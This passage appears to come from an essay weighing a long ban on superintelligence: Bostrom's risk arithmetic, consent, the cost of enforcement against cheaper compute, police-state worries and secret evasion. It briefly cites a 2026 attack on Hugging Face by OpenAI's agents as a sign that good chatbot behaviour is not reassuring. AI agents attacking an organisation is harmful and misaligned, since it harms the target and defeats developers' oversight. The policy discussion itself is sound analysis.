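People can also refuse a bet that looks good on average. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, although the average is the same as not flipping. He allows for this by counting extra years slightly less as a life gets longer, which somewhat lengthens the delays he recommends. Stronger risk aversion would matter more. If an outcome ten times as good counted as only about three times as good (the square root of ten), the break-even risk would fall from 90 to 68 percent.

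Averages also don't show how gains and losses are divided among people. Bostrom writes that the risk in his model can be read as the expected share of people who die. Hardly anyone would accept a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years, but on that reading the simple model would slightly favour it, because it averages 42 years per person (3 percent of 1,400), compared with 40 under the ban.

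A heart patient also chooses whether to have the operation, whereas developers could launch superintelligence without asking most of the people it might kill. Yampolskiy calls betting all of humanity irrational. In a statement from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders objects to leaving the decision to a few technology companies and says that people throughout the world "must determine that future".

But refusing to launch also imposes a choice on others, because a dying person who would gladly take the risk cannot take it alone. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. He suggests that a pause could go on indefinitely if the people in charge were never very old or very sick, because each new group of leaders would have its own reasons for delay.

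Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to develop a cure in time, which supports giving extra weight to those who refuse superintelligence. But the argument from consent is mainly about who should decide, so a later population could accept superintelligence even if today's rejects it.

### Enforcing a ban for decades

Even if a permanent ban did more good than harm, governments would have to keep it effective. Barnett thinks this would get harder every year, because computing gets cheaper and better methods need less of it. In 2023 he cited an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that the computation needed to reach a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If a ban made hardware roughly ten times as expensive to produce, he thought ordinary progress might cancel the increase within a decade.

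Suppose that training a dangerous system costs $10 billion today and that almost anyone could afford it at $10,000. The cost would have to halve about 20 times. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years and the amount of computing needed halved every nine months, this would take under 12 years. If governments stopped hardware from getting cheaper but didn't slow research into training methods, it would take 15 years. If they also slowed that research so that the amount of computing needed halved only every five years, it would take about a century. These figures are illustrative, and the trends could slow without government action, but the calculation suggests that a lasting ban would have to cover research as well as chips.

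Monitoring research is much more intrusive than monitoring data centres. A better method can come from a small experiment and fit in a short paper, so Barnett expects that governments would have to police what people now regard as free speech. They would also have to prevent any country from becoming a refuge for developers. He notes that governments have not eliminated tax havens, even though hosting one brings far less wealth than AI might. He therefore suspects that a lasting pause would need a global police state, and he adds that the habits people learned under it could outlast the pause.

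Barnett would prefer a global police state to an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of showing that it was, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality and act on it. That evidence predates the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The attack makes good behaviour in a chatbot less reassuring, but it does not establish that a catastrophe is close.

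Stein-Perlman thought a pause would make global totalitarianism only slightly more likely, expecting governments to abandon the pause first. Barnett answered that about 26 percent of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies. Manheim compared a moratorium to a stop button, which he thought people couldn't build once they needed it. Ban supporters can also point out that inspecting a few chip factories and very large data centres does not require watching everyone. This argument is good for the first years of a ban, but weaker if dangerous training no longer needs a data centre.

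Superintelligence could concentrate power too, in whichever company or government controlled it. Barnett accepts there is a decent argument for preventing AI because it might enable totalitarianism, but thinks it would be self-defeating to build a totalitarian state for that purpose. Bostrom adds that a ban with an exemption for national security could move the work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. A worldwide ban without one might avoid this, but he thinks it would be more likely to become permanent, because nobody could continue development elsewhere.

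### When a ban ends through evasion

Yampolskiy does not expect enforcement to work forever. In 2024 he told Fridman that leading AI projects were on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but that if a desktop computer could do the job in five years, "regulation will not help". He called much of the regulation of training "security theater". He still strongly supports it because any red tape slows developers and makes them spend money on lawyers instead of computing.

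His position is consistent if the aim is to gain time, but a permanent ban has to do more than gain time. It could still be law after someone had secretly built a superintelligent system without any board approving a safety case. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, with governments able to hold back dangerous models only until the models can run on consumer hardware that nobody can control.

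The people most likely to evade a ban are unlikely to be the most careful. They would have to hide their work from inspectors, and they might skip tests that took time or needed outside experts. If evasion is almost certain eventually, the useful comparison is between the risk of an authorised system now and the risk of a secret one later. A government might then reasonably approve a system that it would refuse if it could enforce the ban forever.

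A ban that will eventually fail can still be worth keeping for now. If careful developers face a 30 percent risk of catastrophe today, and twenty years of research would cut the risk to 10 percent even for a secret project, then a ban that lasts twenty years before failing is safer than no ban. Most people who build a system in secret will want to control it, so they would have good reason to use any safety methods published during the ban.
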